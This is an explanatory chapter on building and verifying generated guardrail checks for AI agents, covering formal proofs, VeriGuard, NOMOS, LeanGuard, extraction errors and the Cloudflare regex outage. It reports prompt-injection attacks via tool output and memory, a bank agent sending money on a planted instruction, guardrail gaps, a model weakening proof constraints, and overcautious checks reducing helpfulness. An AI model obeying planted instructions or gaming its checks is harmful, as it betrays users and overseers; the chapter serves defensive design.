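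Records of past conversations can reveal a misreading without generated tests. For example, a telephone company's policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. Yu and colleagues' system turned this into a ban on payment requests *while* a bill is overdue, the opposite of what the policy intends. Tests based on that reading would have confirmed the ban. When the researchers replayed recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task correctly, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

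## Proving that a check meets its specification

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof shows that the program gives the right result on every input of a stated kind. Suppose a model writes this faulty program for the clinic's rule B (no diagnosis records for nursing staff):

```python
def check_rule_b(role, tables):
    blocked = role == "nursing" and tables[0] == "diagnosis"
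    return "deny" if blocked else "allow"
```

The program looks only at the first table in the list. It correctly denies a nurse's request for the diagnosis table and allows one for the medication table, so it passes both obvious tests. But it allows a nurse's request for medication and diagnosis, in that order, and it crashes if a nurse's request needs no table. Testing reveals these faults only if somebody thinks of such inputs, whereas a proof has to cover them, so any attempt to prove this program correct will fail.

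### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise formal statement of what the program must do. It usually has two parts. The precondition describes what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition describes what must be true afterwards. Computer scientists write the two around the program as {P} program {Q}, called a Hoare triple after Tony Hoare. It means that if P is true at the start, the program will finish and Q will be true at the end. (Many textbooks use a weaker version that doesn't require the program to finish.)

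For rule B, the triple could be:

```
{ role is "physician" or "nursing" }
verdict = check_rule_b(role, tables)
{ verdict is "deny" if and only if
  role is "nursing" and tables contains "diagnosis" }
```

The faulty program doesn't satisfy this specification, but the original does. The original computes `blocked` as `role == "nursing" and "diagnosis" in tables`. The proof has two cases. If the role is "nursing" and the tables include "diagnosis", `blocked` is true and the program returns "deny". Otherwise, `blocked` is false and it returns "allow". These cases cover every list of tables, however long.

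The postcondition needs the words "if and only if". If it only required a denial whenever a nurse requests diagnoses, a program that denied every request would satisfy it.

The precondition records an assumption that another part of the system has to fulfil. If the login system reports "Nursing" with a capital letter, the assumption is false and the program allows everything. Deleting the precondition wouldn't make the proof fail, because "Nursing" is not equal to "nursing", so the postcondition requires "allow".

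### VeriGuard's route from a sentence to a proof

VeriGuard, which Miculicich and colleagues published in October 2025, automates most of this work. The user supplies a rule in ordinary language and a description of the agent. The system then goes through five steps:

1. A model writes a Python function for the rule and lists the values the function needs. In a separate call, it writes constraints, which are if–then statements about what the function must do.
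2. A model looks for ambiguities, logical errors and hidden assumptions, and asks the user about them. It turns the answers into explicit requirements and uses these to revise the function and the constraints.
3. A model writes unit tests, and the system runs them. If a test fails, the model repairs the function, up to a maximum number of attempts.
4. A model converts the constraints into preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, a tool that tries to prove that Python code satisfies such conditions.
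5. If the proof fails, Nagini returns a counterexample or an error trace, and the model uses it to make another revision.

For rule B, a useful question in step 2 would be whether the table `problem_list` counts as a diagnosis record. VeriGuard can also run without a user, and a model then chooses the interpretation that seems most plausible. If the model wrongly excludes `problem_list`, the function, the tests and the proof may all reflect that mistake.

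In simplified form, the conditions for Nagini would look like this:

```python
def check_rule_b(role, tables):
    Requires(role == "physician" or role == "nursing")
    Ensures((Result() == "deny") ==
            (role == "nursing" and "diagnosis" in tables))
    ...
```

`Requires` introduces the precondition and `Ensures` the postcondition. For the faulty program, a counterexample would be a nurse whose request needs the medication and diagnosis tables. This is much more informative to the model than a bare failure message, because the model can trace the input through the code and find that `tables[0]` is wrong.

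In step 5, the model may revise either the function or the constraints, which is sensible because the constraints may be wrong. But the model could also make a failed proof succeed by weakening the constraint that the function violates. Anyone who approved the constraints in step 2 should therefore review the final constraints.

### How much each step contributed

Miculicich and colleagues tested the steps on Agent Security Bench, which simulates attacks on ten agents. Some attacks plant instructions in a tool's output, for example, and others plant them in the agent's memory. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time and measured the share of attacks that succeeded:

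| Latest step added | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Generating the function | 9.97% |
| "Validation" | Average not given; 15% for memory attacks, down from 31.75% |
| A further step, also called "validation" | 0% |
| Formal verification | 0% |

The paper's text uses "validation" for two successive steps. Judging by the order of the method, the second is probably unit testing. Some of the numbers also don't match the paper's main results, where the undefended average is 51.9% and memory attacks succeed 15% of the time without any defence, so the intermediate figures are uncertain.

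Most of the improvement came from having a generated function at all, and attack success had already reached zero before Nagini proved anything. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks. A proof is most useful for inputs that nobody has tested, and a fixed set of attacks can't measure that benefit.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model's constraints can be wrong, so the value of the proof depends on a person confirming that they match what the user wanted. They add that Nagini may be unable to express some complex properties.

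### Specification, program and proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state theorems and prove them. A small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so a proof by a language model is as trustworthy as one by a mathematician. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, used Lean to generate checks from policy documents. For each rule, a model writes a specification, a program and a proof that the two always agree. For rule B, these could be:

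```lean
def Forbidden (role : String) (tables : List String) : Prop :=
  role = "nursing" ∧ "diagnosis" ∈ tables

def denies (role : String) (tables : List String) : Bool :=
  role == "nursing" && tables.contains "diagnosis"

theorem denies_iff (role : String) (tables : List String) :
    denies role tables = true ↔ Forbidden role tables := by
  simp [denies, Forbidden]
```

`Forbidden` is the specification, a mathematical statement that is true or false. `denies` is the program the guardrail runs. The theorem states that the program denies a request exactly when the specification forbids it. The last line makes Lean prove this by unfolding both definitions and simplifying. In the paper's example, a retail rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

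If the proof fails, the model receives feedback and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, a person needs to read only the specification, to confirm that it matches the policy and that the rules don't conflict. For rule B this saves almost no work, because the specification and the program are nearly identical. It would save more for a program that keeps a running count of each patient's appointments, if the specification states only that no patient may have more than two a week.

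Bhat and colleagues tested the approach on the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, and received the customer's information at the start instead of having to ask for it. The score combines whether the agent completed the task and whether it took the required actions.

| Checks in use | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.17% |
| Python, from the policy | 42.11% |
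| Python, from the policy and recorded runs | 71.10% |
| Python, from the policy, recorded runs and task prompts | 87.70% |
| Lean, from the policy, recorded runs and task prompts | 83.77% |

The Lean version scored within four percentage points of the Python checks, which people had validated by hand. But checks based on the policy alone raised the score by only about ten points. Much of the remaining gain came from studying recorded runs, which revealed requirements missing from the policy. For example, the policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Checks based on task prompts use a small model to list the tool calls each task needs, so they partly help the agent finish its work.

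The experiment shows that a model can produce useful checks together with valid proofs. The researchers don't report a comparison with unproved, unreviewed checks from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that the proofs improved the checks.

### What NOMOS checks without a prover

Yu and colleagues took a less demanding approach in NOMOS, published in October 2026. A rule is a short record instead of a program. It names the tools that the rule guards, the condition that blocks or permits them, and the policy sentence behind it. The model must choose the condition from a fixed list of 34, which covers three kinds of customer service. People prepare this list in advance, along with code that evaluates each condition and tables of the tools that can change it and the arguments it reads.

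With this information, ordinary code can find many faulty rules by comparing names. One sentence in a retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that look customers up. With that rule in force, no conversation could have made any progress. The repair removes the lookup tools from the set of blocked tools:

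```python
lookup = {"find_user_id_by_email", "find_user_id_by_name_zip"}
blocked = {"find_user_id_by_email", "find_user_id_by_name_zip",
           "get_order_details", "cancel_pending_order"}  # and others
blocked -= lookup
```

Such defects were common in the model's candidate rules:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that could lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
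| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| All defects | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The candidates include duplicates because the model translated each policy five times. After repairs, rejections and merging, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. In six of its 91 candidates, the condition referred to an argument the tool didn't have. One of its finished rules required customers to log in to an airline system that had no login tool, and would have blocked all 14 tools.

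Yu and colleagues measured the effect against a separate set of reference rules that they wrote by hand. The share of data-changing tool calls that violated those rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made only 116 data-changing calls instead of 353, but it completed slightly more of its tasks.

These static checks show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy. The telecom rule from the previous section passed all of them, even though it reversed the policy by banning payment requests for overdue bills. One of the checks looks for rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them. It examines only one rule at a time, so it can't detect two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

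NOMOS does not cover rules about what an agent may say. It allows or blocks tool calls, and its static checks compare rules with the names and arguments of tools, which chat replies don't have. In one test attack, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular place to the user, so there was no tool call to block. Yu and colleagues regard guardrails that read text as a complement to their system.

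The clinic could therefore use NOMOS for rule B but not for rules A and C. A prover could still verify a program for rule A, because the list of forbidden words is an exact specification. Rule C has no exact specification, so a prover could not verify a program for it.

### LeanGuard proves the rule engine

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) applies proof to the engine that evaluates the rules. Its policies can refer to current data and to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up an order. The paper proves that, for every policy and every history, the engine allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The engine denies the call if data is missing or malformed. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so checking a tool call requires no new proof. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry`,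 a placeholder that Lean accepts in unfinished proofs.

A model drafted 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench, and people corrected them. In tests with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that these rules forbid when they ran without the guardrail that enforces the rules, and none when they ran with it. The absence of violations with the guardrail was expected, since the same rules determined which calls to block and which to count as violations.

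A model judge that read the original policies provides a more independent measure. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guardrail and 6.5% with a version that explained its denials to the agent. Task success was 72.7% without the guardrail and 70.9% with that version, a difference that could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues examined the remaining flagged conversations and found some mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the formal rules.

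### Does a proof make a guardrail safe?

The claim that a proved guardrail is safe rests on at least four premises. Each can fail separately for the clinic's rule B:

| Premise | How it could fail | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets its specification | The program checks only the first table | Yes |
| The specification matches the policy | The specification omits `problem_list` | No |
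| The inputs are true | A nurse uses a computer where a physician is logged in | No |
| Every relevant action passes through the check | The assistant can also read records with a database query that nobody checks | No |

A proof shows that the program meets its specification for every input that satisfies the precondition, assuming that the proof tool itself works correctly. For a program as short as `check_rule_b`, a careful reader could reach nearly the same confidence without a tool. Proof is more useful for longer and more complex programs.

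A proof attempt can occasionally expose a bad specification, such as one with contradictory requirements that no program could satisfy. It can't detect a consistent specification of the wrong rule, or a rule that nobody formalised. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two policy requirements that the compiled rules left out, including one about where refunds may go. Proving the existing rules correct would not have prevented any of those 21.

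A proof assumes that the check's inputs are correct, so errors in them are a separate problem. In VeriGuard, a language model extracts the inputs at run time and can make mistakes. LeanGuard takes most of its facts from the database, but whether a customer has confirmed an action has to come from the conversation. In LeanGuard's experiments, a model simulated the confirmation screen, and some of the model's records were wrong. LeanGuard's proof guarantees that a missing fact will not lead to approval, but a false fact can still lead to it.

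Whether every relevant action passes through the check depends on how engineers connect the guardrail to the rest of the system. If a rule also covers what users read, replies count as relevant actions, but a guardrail for tool calls doesn't inspect them. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard against attacks whose harm lay in the reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the guardrail and 41.0% without it.

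If all four premises are true, the agent's actions comply with the policy, but they are safe only if the policy forbids everything harmful. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues used a policy that allowed payments to anyone the customer had named or who appeared in the customer's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed a planted instruction and sent money to someone in that history. The guardrail correctly allowed these payments under the policy, although the customer had never asked for them. To block them, the bank would need a rule that allows a payment only if the customer requested that particular payment.

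## Finding and fixing errors

A proof can rule out faults in a program, but a wrong verdict can also come from the policy text or the extracted facts. Some errors announce themselves with a crash or an error message. Others are silent and produce a wrong verdict that looks like any other. The table gives examples for the clinic's rule B (no diagnosis records for nursing staff):

| Source | Error that announces itself | Silent error |
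|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The policy names a table that no longer exists, so looking it up fails | The policy forgets student nurses |
| Program | The program calls a function that doesn't exist | The program looks only at the first table |
| Extracted facts | Extraction returns no role | Extraction returns "physician" for a nurse |

Suppose a nurse has seen a diagnosis that the guardrail should have withheld. An engineer can find the source in this order:

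1. Compare the extracted facts with the login record and the database log. If they differ, extraction is at fault.
2. If the facts are right, apply the policy sentence to them by hand. If the result differs from the verdict, the program is at fault.
3. If the result matches the verdict but nobody at the clinic wants it, the policy text is at fault.

### Programs that crash and programs that are wrong

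Xiang and colleagues made GuardAgent's task harder by taking away its toolbox of ready-made functions and its memory of past cases. GPT-4 then had to write the whole access check itself, without examples to imitate. Of its 316 programs for the hospital benchmark, 29 did not run:

| Error | Example | Programs | Repaired automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name error | Calling `CheckAccess` when nobody has defined it | 11 | 8 |
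| Type error | Subtracting a set from a list | 15 | 1 |
| Syntax error | Writing the characters `\n` where a line should end | 3 | 0 |
| All | | 29 | 9 |

GPT-4 made the line-ending mistake in all three programs with a syntax error. The other two examples are invented.

Each automatic repair attempt took about 15 seconds on average. Python's message for a name error includes the missing name, which may explain why the model could repair most of these errors. With the toolbox and memory, every program ran on the first attempt.

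Automatic debugging starts only when Python reports an error, so it never starts for a program that runs and gives the wrong verdict. Here is an invented example for a nurse whose request needs the medication and diagnosis tables:

```python
needed = {"medication"}      # "diagnosis" is missing
forbidden = needed - {"medication", "lab"}
verdict = "deny" if forbidden else "allow"
```

The code is valid Python, `forbidden` is empty and the verdict is "allow". Nothing in the program indicates that a table is missing. To detect the mistake, someone needs a source outside the program for the right answer, such as a test with a known verdict, a specification or a complaint from a patient.

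GuardAgent made silent errors both with and without its toolbox and memory. Without them, it gave 29 wrong verdicts. Twenty programs still crashed after debugging, and each can account for at most one wrong verdict, so at least nine came from programs that ran. Adding the toolbox and memory removed the crashes, but GuardAgent still gave four wrong verdicts. All four came from programs that ran, so debugging couldn't find the errors.

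### One search pattern that stopped Cloudflare

A check can also fail by taking too long. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes such a failure at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. Its firewall compared each web request with thousands of rules written by engineers. A guardrail that uses a generated search pattern can fail in the same way.

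On July 2, 2019, an engineer released a new rule against attacks that plant a script in a web page. The rule's search pattern contained a part that works like this:

```
.*.*=.*
```

The dot stands for any character and the star for any number of repetitions, so the pattern matches anything, followed by anything, an equals sign and anything again. The opening `.*` first matches the whole text. This leaves no equals sign to match, so the search program gives back one character and tries again, which is called backtracking. Because there are two `.*` before the equals sign, the program has to try many ways of dividing the text between them.

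Graham-Cumming counted the steps for some short texts, and also for a version of the pattern that requires a semicolon at the end:

| Text | Steps for `.*.*=.*` | Steps for `.*.*=.*;` |
|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | 23 | 90 |
| `x=` followed by 20 x's | 555 | 5,353 |

The second text is about seven times as long as the first, but checking it takes 24 times as many steps with one pattern and 59 times as many with the other. Even with the simpler pattern, checking 20 x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, because the program has to try every way of dividing the text before it can rule out a match.

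Real web requests are much longer. The rule used up the processing capacity of every Cloudflare server that handled web traffic, and the company lost about 80% of its traffic. Visitors to its customers' sites saw an error page. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

The rule had passed Cloudflare's tests, which sent the firewall a large collection of requests to block or let through but did not measure processor use. Engineers had also planned to run the rule in "simulate" mode, where it would block nothing and they would only count its misses and false alarms. This mode offered no protection against heavy processor use, because the firewall still runs the pattern on every request to find out what the rule would have blocked.

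Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes that contributed to the outage. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had mistakenly removed it a few weeks earlier while changing the firewall to use less processor time. Cloudflare released most software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a few customers, but it sent firewall rules worldwide within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Its procedure allowed this even for rules that weren't urgent.

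The outage also slowed the repair. Engineers identified the firewall as the cause 18 minutes after the release, but they couldn't log in to their control panel because the login service ran on Cloudflare's own network. They needed another seven minutes to switch the firewall off.

Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 firewall rules by hand for similar patterns. It also planned to measure processor use in its tests, release rules in stages, and switch to a search program with a guaranteed limit on its running time. Ken Thompson described a suitable method in 1968. A program using it tracks all possible matches at once and reads each character only once.

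Python's standard search functions backtrack too. The pattern for the clinic's rule A is harmless because it looks for a few fixed words. But a model that has to catch "guaranteed" anywhere before "cure" might write `.*guaranteed.*cure`, which can be slow on long replies that don't match. The clinic can guard against this by setting a time limit on every check and including some very long replies in its tests.

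### Allowing or denying after a crash

Whenever a check crashes or exceeds its time limit, the guardrail still has to do something with the output. Engineers call it "fail-closed" if the guardrail then denies and "fail-open" if it allows. The clinic can set this for each rule:

```python
def run_check(check, facts, default):
    try:
        return check(*facts)
    except Exception as error:
        report(error)
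        return default
```

Python runs the lines after `except` only if the check crashes. `report` stands for a function that alerts an engineer.

For rule B, "deny" is the safer default because nobody can take back a disclosure. For rule A, the clinic might prefer "allow", since a single "guaranteed" does less harm than an assistant that can't answer anyone. The default also affects how soon people notice the fault. If the guardrail denies everything, nurses who can't open any records will complain within minutes. If it allows everything, nobody has a reason to complain, so the clinic wouldn't notice the crash without the call to `report`.

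Research systems differ in how they handle a check that crashes or lacks a fact it needs. Xiang and colleagues counted a verdict as a denial only if the denial message appeared, so a program that crashed before printing anything did not count as denying the request. In *interwhen*, which Bhat and colleagues tested on telecom tasks, a check gives no verdict if a fact is missing, and the agent continues. LeanGuard denies the tool call when a fact is missing.

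Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, 2025, this time because of a crash. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had switched off a firewall rule with a mechanism they had often used, but never on a rule of that type. The firewall's code then tried to look up a value in an object that didn't exist, according to the company's explanation quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025). The code had contained this fault all along, but no earlier change had triggered it.

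Cyber Daily reports that Cloudflare promised better fail-open measures afterwards. A firewall that fails open lets some attacks through until engineers repair it. That may be acceptable to a shop that loses money whenever its site is down, but probably not to a hospital protecting patient records.

### Errors in the policy text

Code that faithfully translates a policy reproduces any mistake in it. For example, GuardAgent's printed policy for web tasks contains a reversed flight condition, `vaccine == false`. The paper's appendix defines the same rule with "vaccine" set to true, so the printed condition may be a misprint.

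The printed hospital policy has a similar error. It introduces the third role as "general admission" but lists its permissions under "general administration". If a program stored the permissions under the first name, it would find none for a user with the second, and an access check like the clinic's would deny that user everything. GPT-4 apparently treated the two names as the same role, since GuardAgent denied none of the 45 permitted requests from administrators. Ordinary code can't infer that, but it can compare the role names in a policy with those in the login system and report any that don't match.

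A missing rule is harder to find because there is no text to compare. Bhat and colleagues looked for missing rules by running the telecom agent on ten training tasks and reading the execution traces, which record what the agent did at each step. Where the policy omitted or contradicted a requirement that the tasks enforced, they corrected the policy text and had the model generate the checks again. They never edited the generated code. They then measured the effect on other tasks.

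One correction changed the rule on adding data to a customer's plan from at most 2 GB to exactly 2 GB. In code, the difference is one character:

```python
allowed = gb <= 2    # from the original policy
allowed = gb == 2    # from the corrected policy
```

An agent that added 1 GB passed the original check but failed the task. With all the corrections from the traces, the agent's score rose from 42.11% to 71.10%. The share of runs that left the customer's account in the expected state rose from 42.0% to 81.2%.

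The translation probably didn't cause the lower score. A person compared all 20 rules of the telecom policy with their formal specifications and found no mismatches. The first set of checks seems to have enforced the written policy correctly, but the policy left out some of what the tasks required.

A company that reads its own traces won't have a benchmark's expected answers to check them against. A trace may show that the agent added 1 GB, but only somebody who knows what the company wants can decide if that was wrong. The gain of 29 percentage points also partly reflects how well the corrected policy matched this benchmark, and a real telephone company may mean "at most 2 GB" literally.

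Vague policies cause a different problem. Bhat and colleagues also generated checks for AgentSafetyBench, a benchmark whose policy is a list of general failures to avoid, such as calling a tool before the agent has the necessary information. The checks raised the agent's safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%, but its helpfulness score on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.24% to 95.38%. Further checks based on the users' requests raised safety to 72.31% and lowered helpfulness to 89.26%. They attribute the loss of helpfulness to checks that err on the side of caution because the policy is vague. Somebody would have to decide which information is "necessary" for each tool before debugging the code could solve this.

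### Errors in the extracted facts

In VeriGuard, a language model supplies the facts for every check. When the system generates a check, it also lists the name and type of each argument the check needs. At run time, the model receives this list, the check's code, and the agent's input, output and context. Its instructions are to read the entire text, combine information from all parts, and return a dictionary with a value for each argument. The prompt for generating checks forbids using ordinary string functions to read arguments, so the model extracts even facts that code could copy exactly.

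Miculicich and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send an email to alex@example.com and to a woman named Dona, whose address isn't in the request. In one version, the agent has looked up Dona's address with a tool, so the model can copy it from the agent's output. In the other version, the model receives only the request but still returns "dona@example.com", which appears nowhere in the text.

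Such a guess could defeat a check. Suppose the agent may only send emails to company addresses, which end in "example.com". If Dona's real address is a private one, the check approves the guessed company address, but the agent sends the email to the private one. Even a proof that the check is correct wouldn't prevent this. The clinic could reduce the risk by requiring every extracted address to appear word for word in the agent's tool call.

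Bhat and colleagues measured how often extraction went wrong in three settings:

| Source of the facts | Method | Values or states | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Ordinary code | 14,587 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' messages | Small language model | 398 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning about a maze | The model that is solving the maze | About 12,000 | 5 (0.04%) | 15 |

A tool call has a name and labelled arguments, so code can copy them without interpreting anything. But in the maze test, the model had to report its current position and its turns so far, which were scattered through its reasoning.

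The lack of errors in values extracted from users' messages is encouraging, but the sample had only 398 values, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The values were also fairly simple, such as a phone number, a country or whether the customer was travelling. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, gave almost the same task results as the small one, which suggests that this kind of extraction doesn't need a strong model.

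Other messages are harder, such as a patient asking the clinic, "Can we move Tuesday's check-up to the day after my scan?" To check the limit of two appointments a week, extraction has to find the date of the scan, add a day and recognise that the patient wants to move an appointment, not add one. People also change their minds halfway through a message, refer to things they wrote earlier and make false statements. A nurse can type "I'm a physician", so the role should come from the login system.

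Small error rates add up when a check needs several facts. Suppose the clinic extracts the patient, the date and the kind of appointment from each message, and each value is correct 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are correct is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941.

About 59 of every 1,000 requests would then have at least one wrong value. At the maze test's rate of 0.04% per value, the figure would be about 1 in 1,000. Some wrong values don't change the verdict, such as a wrong date in a week with no other appointments. Several errors may also occur in the same request, for instance because a message is badly garbled, in which case fewer requests are affected than calculated.

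### When checks help despite extraction errors

Bhat and colleagues also worked out mathematically when checks are still useful if extraction is unreliable. In their model, an agent's run is either compliant or in violation after each step. If a check flags the run, the agent receives feedback and may change course. Six probabilities determine what happens. The last two columns contain invented values:

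| Symbol | Meaning | Good extraction | Poor extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | A compliant run breaks a rule at the next step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| γ | A run in violation recovers without help | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β | The check flags a violation | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| β′ | The check leaves a compliant run alone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| φ<sub>fix</sub> | Feedback repairs a violation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| φ<sub>safe</sub> | A run stays compliant after a false alarm | 0.60 | 0.60 |

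With checks, a compliant run stays compliant at the next step with probability *a*, and a run in violation returns to compliance with probability *b*:

*a* = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ<sub>safe</sub>

*b* = βφ<sub>fix</sub> + (1 − β)γ

Over a long run, the share of time the agent is compliant approaches *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*). Without checks, it approaches γ / (γ + δ), which is 67% for these values. Good extraction gives *a* = 0.885 and *b* = 0.60, which raises compliance to 84%. Poor extraction gives *a* = 0.81 and *b* = 0.35, which lowers compliance to 65%, slightly worse than without checks.

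The researchers proved that checks never reduce the probability of compliance, however many steps the run has, if three conditions hold:

- A compliant run is at least as likely to stay compliant as a run in violation is to recover by itself.
- Feedback on a real violation repairs it at least as often as the agent would without help.
- Either there are no false alarms, or a false alarm is no more likely to lead the agent into a violation than an ordinary step is.

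When the check misses a violation, the agent continues as it would have without the check, so misses alone can't make matters worse. The danger comes from false alarms, which can lead a compliant agent to stop complying. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder feedback, such as asking the agent to consider a suggestion if appropriate.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example with good extraction, the third condition fails because a run has a 60% chance of staying compliant after a false alarm, compared with 90% after an ordinary step. If the run starts out compliant, the checks lower the probability of compliance after one step from 90% to 88.5%, but raise it after two steps from 83% to 85%.

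Bhat and colleagues compared the model with data on two telecom rules. Without checks, they estimated that a compliant run had a 0.45 probability of breaking a rule at each step and never recovered after breaking one. With checks, measured compliance with the two rules rose from 62% to 100%. But the checks flagged every violation and no compliant steps, so the test doesn't show how well the model predicts the effect of extraction errors.

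The model also measures only compliance. If a false alarm stops a patient from booking a permitted appointment but the agent breaks no rule, the formulas don't include that loss. An operator has to weigh such losses separately.

### Repairing a line of code or a judge's prompt

Suppose the clinic's first program for rule A and its model judge have both passed the reply "Your asthma can be cured", and the clinic decides that "cured" should count as a forbidden word. In the program, the cause is visible in the search pattern, and the repair adds two characters:

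```
before:  \b(cure|guaranteed|risk-free)\b
after:   \b(cured?|guaranteed|risk-free)\b
```

The question mark makes the "d" optional. Anyone who understands the pattern can tell that the verdict changes only for replies that contain "cured" and no other forbidden word. The clinic can also run both versions on all its stored replies and read the ones where the verdicts differ. This takes no model calls and would show that the new version blocks "Avoid cured meats before the test".

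The judge is harder to diagnose. It may have passed the reply because the prompt doesn't mention "cured", because of a misleading example, or by chance. Its written reason is only a clue, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict. The clinic could add the reply to the prompt as an example of a violation, but the judge reads the whole prompt every time, so the new example might change its verdict on any reply. For instance, it might start to flag "Most patients recover fully".

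To find such side effects, the clinic has to rerun the judge on its stored replies. Verdicts can vary between runs, so it should test each version of the prompt several times. With 1,000 replies, two versions and three runs per version, that takes 6,000 model calls. A difference between the versions could still be due to chance if it affects only a few replies.

However, editing the prompt can fix more than one error at once. A judge whose prompt includes the example with "cured" may also recognise "healed for good", while the program will miss that phrase until somebody adds it. Clinic staff who can't read code will also find prompts easier to edit.

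Repairs to code can have side effects too, as Cloudflare's engineers found when they removed a safeguard by mistake. The risk increases when a model makes the repair. To correct a check, VeriGuard prompts the model to return the complete corrected function, so the model may also change lines unrelated to the error. Someone should compare the old and new versions line by line and rerun all the earlier tests, not only the one that failed.

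Bhat and colleagues correct the policy and then generate the checks again. This keeps the two consistent, but the model may translate unchanged rules differently the second time. Editing the code directly avoids that problem but leaves the mistake in the policy, so the mistake may return the next time a model generates the checks. If the clinic adds "cured" to the program by hand, it should therefore also add the word to rule A.

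## Generated checks compared with a model's judgement

The usual argument for generated checks over model judges is that a program always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. Xiang and colleagues make this argument for GuardAgent, which they consider more reliable than guardrails that work only in natural language. Hong and colleagues add that a judge can make forbidden actions rarer but can't rule them out, because nobody can work out its verdicts in advance.

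### The argument from determinism

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A program returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same inputs.
2. The guardrail runs the same program every time.
3. The same situation always produces the same inputs.
4. A guardrail that always treats the same situation alike is more reliable than one whose verdicts vary.

Programs give the same verdict each time they run on the same input, apart from a few that read the clock or draw random numbers. A check that the model writes once stays the same until someone changes it, but GuardAgent writes a new program for each output, so its verdict on a given request can vary, as it can when a model judges the output directly.

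The inputs to a generated check are repeatable if ordinary code copies them from a tool call or a login record. In VeriGuard, a model extracts the inputs from the agent's data, and it may extract different inputs from the same data on another run.

Even if the program and its inputs never vary, the verdict can be wrong. The faulty version of `check_rule_b`, which looks only at the first table, makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations purely at random, while a program always misses one kind of violation that makes up 5% of the total. Both have a recall of 95%, but they behave differently:

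| Situation | Judge with random misses | Program with fixed misses |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic runs the guardrail three times and takes the majority verdict | Misses fall to 0.7% | Misses stay at 5% |
| A nurse sends the same forbidden request 20 times | 64% chance that at least one gets through | All get through or none do |
| The guardrail passes a test once | It may fail the same test tomorrow | It passes until someone changes the program |

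Real judges fall somewhere between the two columns, because a judge that misreads a phrase once will often misread it again.

Determinism therefore helps mainly with testing and repair. The clinic can correct an error in a program and know that the same input won't cause it again. But determinism doesn't make the first version of the program accurate, so comparing its accuracy with a judge's requires experiments.

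### VeriGuard against a judge with the same inputs

Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a model judge on Agent Security Bench, the set of simulated attacks on ten agents. The judge received the same inputs as VeriGuard but assessed compliance directly instead of writing a function. Both reduced the attack success rate to zero for all four kinds of attack and all four models tested. The researchers conclude that strong models can already detect such violations, and that the harder problem is to stop the malicious part of an agent's work without disrupting the rest.

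The difference was in how many of their original tasks the agents completed while under attack:

| Model | Judge, average in the paper | Judge, recalculated | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

The recalculated column is the mean of the judge's printed scores for the four kinds of attack. It differs from the paper's average for two models, so the paper's table must contain a mistake. VeriGuard is ahead by at least eight percentage points with either average.

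This lead may have little to do with code. The researchers also tried several responses to a violation, using VeriGuard's verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash each time:

| Response to a violation | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
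| Halt the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

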